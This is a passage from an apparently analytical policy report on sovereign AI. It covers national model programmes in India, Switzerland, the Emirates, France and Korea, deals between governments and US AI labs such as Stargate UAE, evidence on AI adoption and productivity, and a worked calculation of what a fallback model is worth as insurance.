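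Maintaining a good service may be harder than launching it. Singh and Sengupta warned in late 2025 that India risked building "sovereign inputs" without "sovereign outcomes", because it had no coordinated way to update models and correct their behaviour after release. They also considered models the weak part of India's programme, but they wrote before Sarvam released its newer models.

### Apertus and Ticino's translator

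Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, using Alps, a public supercomputer with Nvidia chips, and released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times as many as SK Telecom planned for A.X K1. Renting that much computing power would cost about $13 million to $25 million at the same guessed prices.

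The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, and presents the canton's choice as a typical trade-off in which a government accepts a weaker model in return for control.

Ticino could have had much of that control by running any other open-weight model on its own server. Llama Scout was also a fairly weak comparison. It came out in April 2025, so a newer open model might outperform both it and Apertus, especially after the same fine-tuning. Apertus adds openness about how it was made. Its developers published the training data and methods as well as the weights, and they left out websites that had asked AI companies not to use them. A public body worried about copyright can check the training data, which it can't do with Llama.

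The case is still encouraging because the canton had a specific job for the model and tested it on that job. Translation suits a small model well because the model is given the text to work from, so it needs less general knowledge, and an official who knows both languages can spot mistakes.

### Falcon and bargaining power

The United Arab Emirates had an early success with Falcon 180B, the largest openly available model when Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released it in September 2023. (Joshi credits Falcon to the Emirati conglomerate G42, but the institute developed it.) Falcon 180B beat Meta's Llama 2 on common tests but fell short of GPT-4. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. The training works out at about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

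The institute left that race. Its main Falcon releases in 2024 and 2025 had at most 34 billion parameters, small enough to run cheaply, and some specialised in Arabic. Another prominent Emirati model, K2-Think, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Chavez points out that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released it only months after the Emirates' Stargate data-centre project with American companies was announced.

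A national model might also give a country more bargaining power by showing foreign suppliers that it has an alternative. The Emirates' experience offers little support for this. Joshi writes that the Biden administration restricted exports to the country in 2023 because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. Falcon was doing very well that same year. The Emirates then moved closer to Washington, and gained leverage by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies. Joshi puts Emirati spending on AI since the start of 2024 at $148 billion, at home and abroad. American officials probably gave little weight to a model that anyone can download, compared with spending on that scale.

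Falcon may also have helped indirectly, by attracting researchers and making the Emirates look like a serious partner. In 2026 G42 agreed with a local university and the American chip company Cerebras to set up a large supercomputer in India, under Indian data rules. Joshi treats the deal as a good example of the "managed interdependence" that Tanner and colleagues also recommend. The deal gives India more computing power, though still on American chips.

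### Mistral

Mistral, a French developer, is using private money to expand its computing capacity. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Mistral aims to have 200 megawatts of capacity across Europe by the end of 2027, which would be less than a twentieth of what Leicht's joint frontier project would need.

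Mistral has to repay that debt, so unlike a university or a ministry, it needs customers. Governments have bought its cloud services but have become less keen to build on its models. Chavez found no new national projects based on Mistral models announced between February and the end of 2025, although Morocco has since agreed to develop Arabic and Amazigh models with the company.

### Were they ever meant to match the frontier?

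Critics say that governments are paying for weaker copies of models they could download for free. Defenders usually reply that nobody intended them to match frontier models. That is a fair defence of Apertus, which its developers built for openness and Swiss languages, and of Sarvam's work in clinics.

It doesn't fit South Korea, which set a target of 95 per cent. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, now argues that "not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model", and that companies also care about cost, speed and security. That is a good argument, but it came after the original target was no longer achievable. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says the first project's purpose was itself to build a frontier model (Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). At least one contestant still sees it that way. Lim Woo-hyung,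 co-head of LG AI Research, said in August that a much larger model was a necessary step towards competing with the frontier (안 and 서 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

The government has added a second programme without ending the first. It plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a frontier project from March 2027. Most of this is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, and participating companies must match the government's investment. Leicht's frontier plan called for about 3 million chips, so Korea's project is tiny by comparison, even allowing for its newer chips. Its stated aim is only to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

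Korea can already download those models, so the project would justify its $3.5 billion cost mainly as insurance in case Chinese developers stopped publishing or American rules made their models risky to use. If it worked, it could also make the first programme redundant. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it is available. Leicht warned that such projects are hard to cancel, and the Korean government is responding to a missed target by funding a second programme alongside the first.

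Prestige is also part of the motive. When the ministry announced the August results, vice minister Ryu Je-myung said they strengthened Korea's position as one of the world's top three AI powers. A country could benefit from that reputation if it persuaded good researchers to stay. But the ministry had just dropped the model with the best international score, and an industry official told Nam that eliminated companies risked looking technically weak.

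### The missing usage figures

Whether these programmes wasted money depends mostly on whether people use the models when they have a choice. The best single measure would be the share of staff who still choose the national model after six months in offices that also offer a foreign one. If most did, it would be hard to attribute their choice to prestige. For Ticino, the equivalent would be how many pages the system translates each month and how long officials spend correcting them. For Sarvam, it would be how many patients come back and whether they reach a doctor sooner.

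None of the four programmes seems to publish usage figures regularly. CNAS's project entries list budgets, licences and chips, but have no field for users. The Korean ministry praised SK Telecom's "large-scale commercial deployments" and Upstage's link with the web portal Daum without saying how many people used either. Joshi describes Sarvam's health service but doesn't say how many patients use it. Download counts for open models are public, but they include automated downloads and miss people who use a copy on somebody else's server.

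Korea's contest produced some evidence from users. In it, 185 members of the public and the heads of 49 AI start-ups rated the models, and the public gave LG's model the highest score, 7.6 out of 10. Both groups were testing the models for the contest, so their ratings don't show whether anyone would later use one at work.

The ministry could find out fairly easily, because it supplies the three remaining teams with chips and plans to choose two finalists in February 2027. It could require each team to report how many monthly users it has, how many of them return, and how much of the use comes from the team's own companies.

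## What partnerships with leading labs have delivered

Governments with a national model still make deals with American labs. Abu Dhabi released Falcon in 2023, and less than two years later it agreed to host a data centre for OpenAI. Ministers tend to announce any agreement with a lab as a "partnership", whether it commits companies to spending billions or is non-binding.

### Four kinds of deal

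| Kind of deal | Example | What it usually binds |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum between a lab and a government | Anthropic and Rwanda | Nobody, since either side can let it lapse |
| National subscription | ChatGPT accounts for a country's civil servants | The lab, to provide accounts for the paid period on its own terms |
| Jointly financed data centre | Stargate UAE | Builders, lenders and tenants, to build and to pay |
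| Technology agreement between governments | The US–UAE framework of May 2025 | Nobody, until one government writes it into its own rules |

Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda, signed in February 2026, is a fairly typical memorandum. It runs for three years and covers health, education and public services. Anthropic promised government developers access to its models, training and free usage credits. These promises are modest and should be easy to keep. But if a Rwandan clinic came to depend on Claude, the memorandum would give it no right to keep using the model once the credits ran out. Neither side seems to have published usage figures.

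Even large data centre projects can start with loosely worded agreements. The American networking company Cisco joined Stargate UAE by signing a memorandum that "envisions" a site with a target capacity of 1 gigawatt, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The obligations become firmer once someone borrows money and hires builders, but those contracts mostly cover construction and rent, and needn't require anyone to serve the host country's hospitals.

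### Whose campus is it?

The United Arab Emirates has committed the most to this kind of partnership. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster expected to cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

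Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the project. According to the business news service EnterpriseAM, G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it.

American companies will use most of the computing power. It is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. The Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. A hospital in Abu Dhabi would therefore probably use OpenAI's models much as the hospital in Lisbon does, as a customer of American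 companies, though the machines would be closer.

OpenAI also promised that the Emirates would be the first country with nationwide access to ChatGPT. People there could already use ChatGPT, so the promise adds little unless OpenAI's tools are adopted in government, health care and education. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished cluster will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Even if he is right, having that capacity nearby doesn't give those institutions a right to use it.

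### Chips and power by late 2026

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Emirati official, promised them for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December 2026 that the first phase was complete, with two buildings for the 200 megawatts. The project seems to have missed the third quarter but finished this phase within the year. Finished buildings can still lack chips, so the report doesn't show how much computing power is running.

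The first phase of Stargate UAE is only 4 per cent of the planned campus. G42 had no confirmed completion dates for the rest when it spoke to Gulf News for *New update on Stargate UAE*.

Getting the chips took a year. In November 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said the first batch arrived in May 2026.

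A GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, according to an analyst estimate in Merit Street Media's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would need about 68 megawatts, a third of the first phase's 200 megawatts. The full first phase could run about 100,000 chips, or fewer after allowing for cooling, which is only a fifth of one year's reported quota. Buildings and electricity on the campus therefore look like a tighter limit than American permission, at least for now. Electricity could remain a problem, since *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the full campus's consumption at up to a quarter of the country's current demand.

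The war with Iran has also changed the plan. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target and showing a map of its supposed location. People familiar with the project told Reuters that it would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. Officials were considering underground halls, and mountain sites for military data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

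Emirati data-residency rules worsened the disruption from the earlier Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres. Amazon normally lets customers keep backups in another country, but the rules limited this, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Banks and payment services had severe outages. A government that wants to keep its data at home and its services running during a war needs either several well-separated sites or an agreement to keep encrypted copies abroad.

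### What the Emirates gave in return

The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. They also promised strict measures to prevent the technology from being diverted, including checks on who uses the computers. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would match in America what it builds at home, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer", according to AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

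It isn't clear what the promise on China covers. K2-Think, the Emirati model based on Alibaba's Qwen, came out after the campus announcement. Making it required no contract with Alibaba, so perhaps a downloaded model doesn't count as a tie to China.

The Emirates got a large reward in July 2026, when the US eased its export rules. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and a list of American companies operating in the country receive advanced chips without a licence. The Emirates also joined a group of countries, mostly NATO members and other allies, with easier access to military and dual-use goods.

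The privilege is limited. The Emirates spent heavily to free some of its institutions from a restriction that most European countries never faced. According to the rule, the US was then enforcing its worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips only for certain groups of countries and for companies with parent companies in China or similar countries. A Portuguese bank could generally buy the same chips without a licence, even though Portugal hadn't promised to invest anything, while an Emirati bank that isn't on the approved list still needs a licence.

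G42's approval also requires it and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* describes the approval as expiring automatically on that date unless the Commerce Department says otherwise. The Emirates' national champion might therefore have to become American to keep its easy access to chips, which would probably give American courts and regulators much more power over it than they have now.

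The rule is binding law, unlike the framework behind it, but there is little assurance that it will last. The department issued it without advance notice or public comment, because export rules are exempt from the usual procedure, and could withdraw it just as quickly.

### Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia has tried to keep more options open. HUMAIN, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, presents itself as an alternative to both American and Chinese AI and has invested heavily in Arabic models. Chatham House notes that Huawei Cloud also supports the Saudi government's use of cloud services and has partnerships across the telecoms industry.

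HUMAIN got the same American approval as G42 in November 2025, for up to 35,000 chips. It says it is on schedule to build more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, but those chips would use only about 1 per cent of that. In September 2026 it was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. The company could raise the rest in stages as customers sign up, but its plans for reaching the target are so far much less well documented than the target itself.

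Saudi Arabia didn't join the favoured export group in July. The official reasons for promoting the Emirates included their part in the war against Iran as well as trade and investment, so Washington wasn't necessarily punishing Saudi Arabia for dealing with Huawei. A country can't easily tell from this case which kinds of help Washington was rewarding.

### Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain's technology agreement with the United States shows how little such agreements can bind even close allies. The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal in September 2025 to bring their AI industries together and to cooperate on nuclear energy and quantum computing. The deal is a memorandum that expressly creates no legal obligations, and its start is linked to progress on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 Washington suspended it as leverage in a trade dispute over issues that included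 Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

American companies announced large British investments alongside the deal, including $30 billion from Microsoft, but these were commercial plans that didn't depend on the memorandum. The deal also called for closer work between the two countries' AI testing institutes. The institutes have continued to work together, including on a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but they had been testing models together since 2024, so little of this cooperation can be attributed to the deal.

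Even if the deal worked perfectly, it did not guarantee that a British hospital could keep using an American model or would get help moving to another one.

### The American AI Exports Program

The US government now offers a more standard product. In April 2026 the Commerce Department opened applications for the American AI Exports Program, under which American companies form consortia to compete for federal support to sell AI to foreign buyers. The July 2025 executive order behind the programme describes a full package that includes chips and servers, cloud services and networking, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health or farming.

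The companies apply, and the buyer gets what its contract with them provides. Federal loans or guarantees could make the package cheaper, which matters a lot to a country that can't finance a data centre, but this financing doesn't commit the government to letting the models keep running.

When applications opened, CNAS argued that the programme needed a better answer to buyers' worries about sovereignty. It recommended helping to pay for confidential computing to protect sensitive data, and offering American open-weight models to countries that want more control. It also wanted the government to favour bids with local partners. It cited Honduras, where the Californian company MeetKai set up a national AI platform through Hondutel, the state telecoms company. The partnership gave MeetKai the regulatory standing and government access it lacked.

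These would be real improvements. The open-weight option is the most valuable because a buyer could keep running the model after a dispute. The local partner does less to keep a service running. If MeetKai's own suppliers withdrew, Hondutel would still have the customers and regulatory approvals but might have no AI service to sell.

Two months before the June order, CNAS suggested that fears of American "kill switches" might be overblown. The think tank's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Lawfare, 2026) was more accurate in observing that many countries want sovereign AI because they fear Washington will change the rules or restrict access. A sales programme can't do much about that fear unless the seller's government also gives up some of its freedom to interfere.

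### Did partners do better in June 2026?

Countries with partnerships got no visible benefit when the US forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models. British and Emirati users lost access to them at the same time as users in countries with no deal, and the first customers to get Mythos 5 back were American. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw "without regard to alliances".

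This is only a partial test, because the Emirates' main partner was OpenAI, whose existing models stayed on sale. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 is more relevant. The published terms of Stargate UAE don't promise that Emirati ministries would be among the first customers approved for such a model.

Hosting the computers wouldn't have helped either, because the June order applied to foreigners abroad as well as in America. A copy of the model in Abu Dhabi would have been as off limits to Emirati users as one in Virginia. If OpenAI received a similar order, its chips in Abu Dhabi could end up serving only Americans.

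Partnership did seem to improve the Emirates' access to chips. The country got its new export status ten days after Washington lifted the June controls, so within a month the US government had tightened its access to models and loosened its access to hardware. This makes some sense from Washington's point of view, because American companies sell the chips and will run most of them, whereas officials thought a model with weak safeguards could help hackers anywhere. A foreign government should probably negotiate for models and chips separately, and not assume that being trusted with one means being trusted with the other.

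### Can mutual investment restrain the supplier?

Supporters of the Emirati approach think both sides now have too much to lose from ending the partnership. OpenAI and Oracle will depend on a $30 billion site in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates have reaffirmed a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. If Washington stopped chip exports to the Emirates, American companies would have half-empty buildings there and American projects might lose an investor. The July rule is some evidence for this view, since the Commerce Department cited over $1 trillion of existing Emirati investment as one reason for it.

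But a host government can also use foreign investments as leverage against the investor. A data centre that the Emirates help to finance in Texas is under American law, and Washington could freeze the Emirates' stake in a serious dispute. The American-owned servers in Abu Dhabi give the Emirates more protection because Emirati police could seize them, although this would work only once, since no American company would send another chip. Money that the Emirates have promised but not yet spent probably gives them more influence than money they have already spent, because they can delay it without breaking any law.

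The arrangement also depends heavily on the current American administration. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military* (Freifeld, 2026) reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump cryptocurrency company. Warren also raised reported concerns about technology reaching China. A future administration that shared her concerns might start by reviewing G42's access, and large investments in America might not prevent that.

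The opposite worry is that the Emirates can no longer leave their American partnerships. They have given up Chinese partners, let American companies run their largest cluster, and may have to let G42 become American too. Caffarra's warning to European factories about losing their alternatives also applies to the Emirates.

The Emirates may not have given up much at the chip layer. Huawei's output is tiny next to Nvidia's, and China wants most of it for itself, so no second supplier could have filled a 5-gigawatt campus. Alternatives are much easier to find at the model layer, where an Emirati ministry could download a Chinese or French open-weight model in an afternoon.

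The ministry would still need chips that OpenAI and Oracle don't control, so G42's own share of the imports is the most useful part of the deal for Emirati sovereignty, even though American companies get about four times as many chips. Chips that G42 has installed by April 2027 should keep working whatever happens to the company's status. If G42 hasn't become an American company by then, it may again need the US government's permission to import more.

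## Where the economic gains arise and what sovereignty costs

The Emirates led the world in AI use before the first shipment of American chips reached G42 in May 2026. In the first quarter of that year, 70.1 per cent of working-age people there used generative AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

A country can gain much from AI without producing it, because it can earn money by using AI, hosting data centres or owning AI companies. Power is harder to get under an assumption described in *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), which is that a state controls AI only as far as it can build, own and reproduce the technology. By that standard, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China qualify.

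### Using AI without building it

Microsoft measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It bases this on anonymised data about its own software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The newest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, come from press accounts of Microsoft's report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

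| Country | Second half of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 16.3% | 18.8% |

Singapore has no frontier developer but ranked second for AI adoption in Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), while the United States, which trains most of the best models, ranked 21st. The report attributes the leading countries' high adoption to early investment in digital infrastructure, skills and government use. An earlier edition concluded that countries can adopt AI quickly without frontier models or data centres of their own, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates*.

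Singapore's workers seem to be ahead of their employers in adopting AI. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports a Microsoft survey in which 66 per cent of AI users in Singapore said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, compared with 58 per cent worldwide. Only 24 per cent of the Singapore users thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy. These answers don't measure Singapore's economic gains, because Microsoft sells AI to offices and people may overrate their own work.

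South Korea's rise complicates the case for its national model contest, because Microsoft links part of the rise to GPT-5, an American model that was much better at Korean than its predecessors. OpenAI's models improved in Japanese too. On one general knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50 per cent in Japanese and 70 per cent in English. On a harder version, GPT-5 scored 87 per cent in Japanese and 85 per cent in English. Foreign developers evidently have good reasons to serve large, rich language markets, but those reasons apply less to languages such as Santali.

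High AI use doesn't prove that AI made a country richer. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, finds a strong correlation between AI use and GDP, but rich countries would probably use more of any new software.

AI use among individuals can also differ from use among firms. Ireland came fourth in Microsoft's table for the first quarter of 2026, which counts people who use AI for personal tasks that add nothing to Irish exports, such as finding a recipe. But in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analysed a European Central Bank survey of about 6,000 firms and found that Ireland and Italy had the lowest adoption of the 12 countries covered.

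### What has it done for productivity?

Most firms that use AI haven't noticed a productivity gain yet. Between November 2025 and January 2026, research teams asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. According to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), 69 per cent of firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29 per cent.

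The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 per cent and reducing employment by 0.7 per cent, for a net rise in output of about 0.8 per cent. They used AI themselves for about an hour and a half a week.

Light use probably explains a lot of this. About 70 per cent of the euro area firms used AI in some way, but only 7 per cent described their use as significant. Ferrando and colleagues find no statistically significant difference in average productivity between users and non-users, but users in information technology and research reported higher productivity than non-users in the same sector.

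The most encouraging European estimate is a 4 per cent rise in labour productivity at firms that adopt AI. It comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper covering more than 12,000 European and American firms. Well-run firms may be both more productive and quicker to adopt AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The researchers instead matched each European firm with similar American firms and used those firms' adoption rate to measure how exposed that kind of firm was to AI.

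This method works only if American adoption is linked to the European firm's productivity solely through the firm's own adoption. If the same industries were booming in America and Europe for another reason, the 4 per cent estimate would be too high. The paper found no job losses in the short run. Medium and large firms got most of the gains, and investment in software, data and training increased them.

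A country may not need frontier models for all of this. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for the European association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) also finds a positive link between adoption and productivity, which is strongest for image recognition and process automation. A camera that spots faulty parts on a production line usually runs on a small specialised model, so a factory could keep it working through a cut-off like June's.

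Better models may still save time on checking. In a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, 56 per cent of euro area workers who used AI said they completed more work. Among those who didn't, the most common explanation was the extra time spent on review, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). If a frontier model makes half as many mistakes, a tax inspector might need less time to check the letters it drafts, a saving that a benchmark score wouldn't show.

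Owning the AI industry hasn't yet brought the United States a large productivity gain either. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

All of this evidence is about the past, and much of it predates the models of 2026. It gives a finance minister good reason to expect some gain from wider use of AI, but not a particular amount.

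### What a data centre brings its host

A data centre brings in a lot of investment, but much of the money leaves the country to pay for chips. If a company builds a $30 billion site in Portugal and buys the chips from Nvidia, national accounts record the chips as investment and then subtract them as imports. Portuguese builders and electricians gain during construction, but there is much less work for local people afterwards. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the legislature's audit commission found in 2024 that a typical one employs about 50 people full-time. Construction can take 1,500 workers at its peak.

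Selling electricity to data centres brings in more income but also creates a larger problem. A 1-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, about a sixth of what Portugal now consumes. At $68 a megawatt-hour, it would pay about $600 million a year, some of which would go on fuel, new power plants and grid connections. If the extra demand also raised prices by $5 a megawatt-hour, Portugal's other customers would pay roughly $250 million more a year. Ireland already has demand on this scale. Data centres used 22 per cent of its metered electricity in 2024, according to its statistics office.

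How much tax a government collects depends on the deal it makes with the company. A yearly tax of 1 per cent on the value of a $30 billion site would raise $300 million at first, then less as the chips lost value. But governments often offer tax breaks to attract these sites, and an international company has some freedom over where it reports its profits.

Under generous assumptions, the host might receive a little under $1 billion a year from electricity, property tax and 500 salaries. In Portugal, whose economy is worth roughly $350 billion, the executives' 0.29 per cent average gain from using AI would be worth about $1 billion, and the 0.8 per cent rise in output they expect would be worth $2.8 billion.

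Hosting data centres is a reasonable business for a country with spare electricity, but a poor growth strategy for one without it. Hosting may also improve a country's position in negotiations over access, a benefit not counted in these calculations.

### Who gets the profits?

Importing AI sends some of the gains abroad. The amount is hard to measure because trade statistics generally count AI subscriptions with other computer services. Portugal produces about 0.3 per cent of world output. If it also accounted for 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's $65 billion in annual sales, it would pay the company about $200 million a year. Payments to other developers and cloud companies might bring the total to several times that.

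A country can pay such a bill and still benefit substantially, provided suppliers compete. A supplier with no rivals could charge almost as much as its model was worth to the customer. A hospital that saves €1 million a year with AI would gain little if the subscription rose to €950,000. An open-weight model that saved it €800,000 would limit what the supplier could charge, even if the hospital never installed it.

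Owning AI companies can be lucrative. Carollo and colleagues find that American AI developers have grown so fast that they already make up a noticeable share of the software industry's output. These companies pay high salaries, and if they become reliably profitable, their home country can tax the profits. But most are still borrowing heavily, and a government that founded one now would compete with companies that have far more customers.

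Countries can get some of the owners' gains more cheaply. Norway has no frontier developer, but it came third in Microsoft's table for early 2026, and its sovereign wealth fund owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft. Countries that make equipment for the industry can also do well. Carollo and colleagues report that the data-centre boom has raised the price of memory chips, which benefits South Korean chipmakers but makes data centres more expensive to build. Neither shares nor memory chips would give a hospital a working model if access to foreign models were cut off.

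### Allas's case for pricing sovereignty

A country can therefore get most of the benefits of using AI without producing it, but it may still want to pay for some protection. *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back*, Mohanty's article for the consultancy Oxford Economics, describes the tension between economic security and the gains AI can offer. To deal with this tension, the British economist Tera Allas (2026) proposes in *AI and sovereignty*, an essay from October, that governments ask which layers and uses justify the cost of sovereignty. Allas thinks it is a mistake to look for an exact definition of control.

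The answer depends on what a country could use instead. Allas cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of concentrated trade, and describes four kinds of alternative. Only one of the examples mentions AI (using a dictionary instead of AI to translate a text), but each kind has a fairly close equivalent in AI.

| Alternative | Allas's example | A possible equivalent in AI |
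|---|---|---|
| A similar product | Synthetic vanillin for vanilla from Madagascar | An open-weight model for a closed one |
| A different way to make it | Two industrial processes for the same white pigment | A small model that looks up official pages, instead of a large one that knows the answer |
| Older technology | A paper street atlas for Google Maps | Staff who write the letters themselves |
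| Rebuilding from scratch | Making fighter jets again after decades of buying them | A joint frontier project |

This usefully corrects the idea that a country is either sovereign or helpless, but it is probably too optimistic about how quickly a country can switch to a substitute. A chocolate factory that loses its vanilla supply can use up its stock while it arranges to buy vanillin. An AI service stops the day access is cut off, so a substitute helps only if it is already installed. American AI companies are also less independent of one another than they look, since one government can give orders to all of them.

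People also forget how to use older technology. Allas notes that navies never fully retire celestial navigation, but they have to keep teaching it. After years of AI summaries, a hospital may have fewer doctors who can read a thick file quickly.

Allas compares sovereignty to insurance against an unlikely but very damaging event. The main example is Britain's F-35 fighter jets. The government says there is no "off switch", but the aircraft depend on American software updates and spare parts, so they would gradually deteriorate if Washington withdrew support. To decide how much to spend on avoiding this, Britain would estimate the likelihood of a withdrawal and the extra costs it would bring, then compare the result with the price of the alternative.

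### A fallback as insurance

The same method works for AI, with invented numbers. Suppose AI supports $50 billion of a country's yearly output. If the 0.8 per cent that executives expect is right, the country's economy would have to be about $6 trillion, somewhat larger than Germany's. A smaller country can scale both dollar figures down in proportion.

Suppose the country loses access to all foreign models for three months, a period in which AI would normally support $12.5 billion of output. Without a fallback, the country loses 60 per cent of this, or $7.5 billion, while with one it loses 20 per cent, or $2.5 billion. The fallback saves $5 billion. If the chance of such a cut-off is 5 per cent a year, the fallback is worth $250 million a year on average.

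As a formula, the yearly value of the fallback is

p × d × V × (a − b)

where p is the yearly chance of a cut-off, d is its length in years, V is the yearly output that AI supports, and a and b are the shares lost without and with a fallback.

The government could instead require everyone to use the domestic model all the time, so that a foreign cut-off would change nothing. But if the domestic model yields 10 per cent less value, the requirement costs $5 billion a year, 20 times what the fallback is worth.

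Compared with the fallback, this is like selling your car because it might break down, when you could keep a bicycle in the garage.

### When the conclusion flips

The table compares average yearly losses under different assumptions. It leaves out the cost of running the fallback, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimated at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Yearly risk | Length of cut-off | No fallback | With a fallback | Everyone on the domestic model |
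|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 days | $74 million | $25 million | $5 billion |
| 5% | 3 months | $375 million | $125 million | $5 billion |
| 20% | 3 months | $1.5 billion | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 20% | 1 year | $6 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 50% | 1 year | $15 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

If the fallback costs $100 million a year, it isn't worth buying against a 5 per cent risk of an 18-day cut-off, because it would save only about $49 million a year on average. The risk would have to be about 10 per cent to justify the expense. For a three-month cut-off, a 2 per cent risk is enough.

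Requiring the domestic model is better than having no protection once p × d exceeds one-sixth. That is a yearly risk of about 17 per cent for a year-long cut-off, or about 67 per cent for a three-month one. The requirement is better than the fallback only when p × d reaches about one-half, which would take a year-long cut-off every two years or a three-month cut-off twice a year. A country that expected this should stop relying on its supplier, but nothing in the record so far suggests that allies face a risk that high.

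The 5 per cent risk of a complete cut-off is a guess, because losing every American model at once has never happened. June's withdrawal is a poor guide, since most customers could switch to an older model and probably lost far less than 60 per cent of the value they got from AI. The fallback's value is proportional to the risk. If the risk is 1 per cent, protection against a three-month cut-off is worth up to $50 million a year, and if it is 20 per cent, up to $1 billion.

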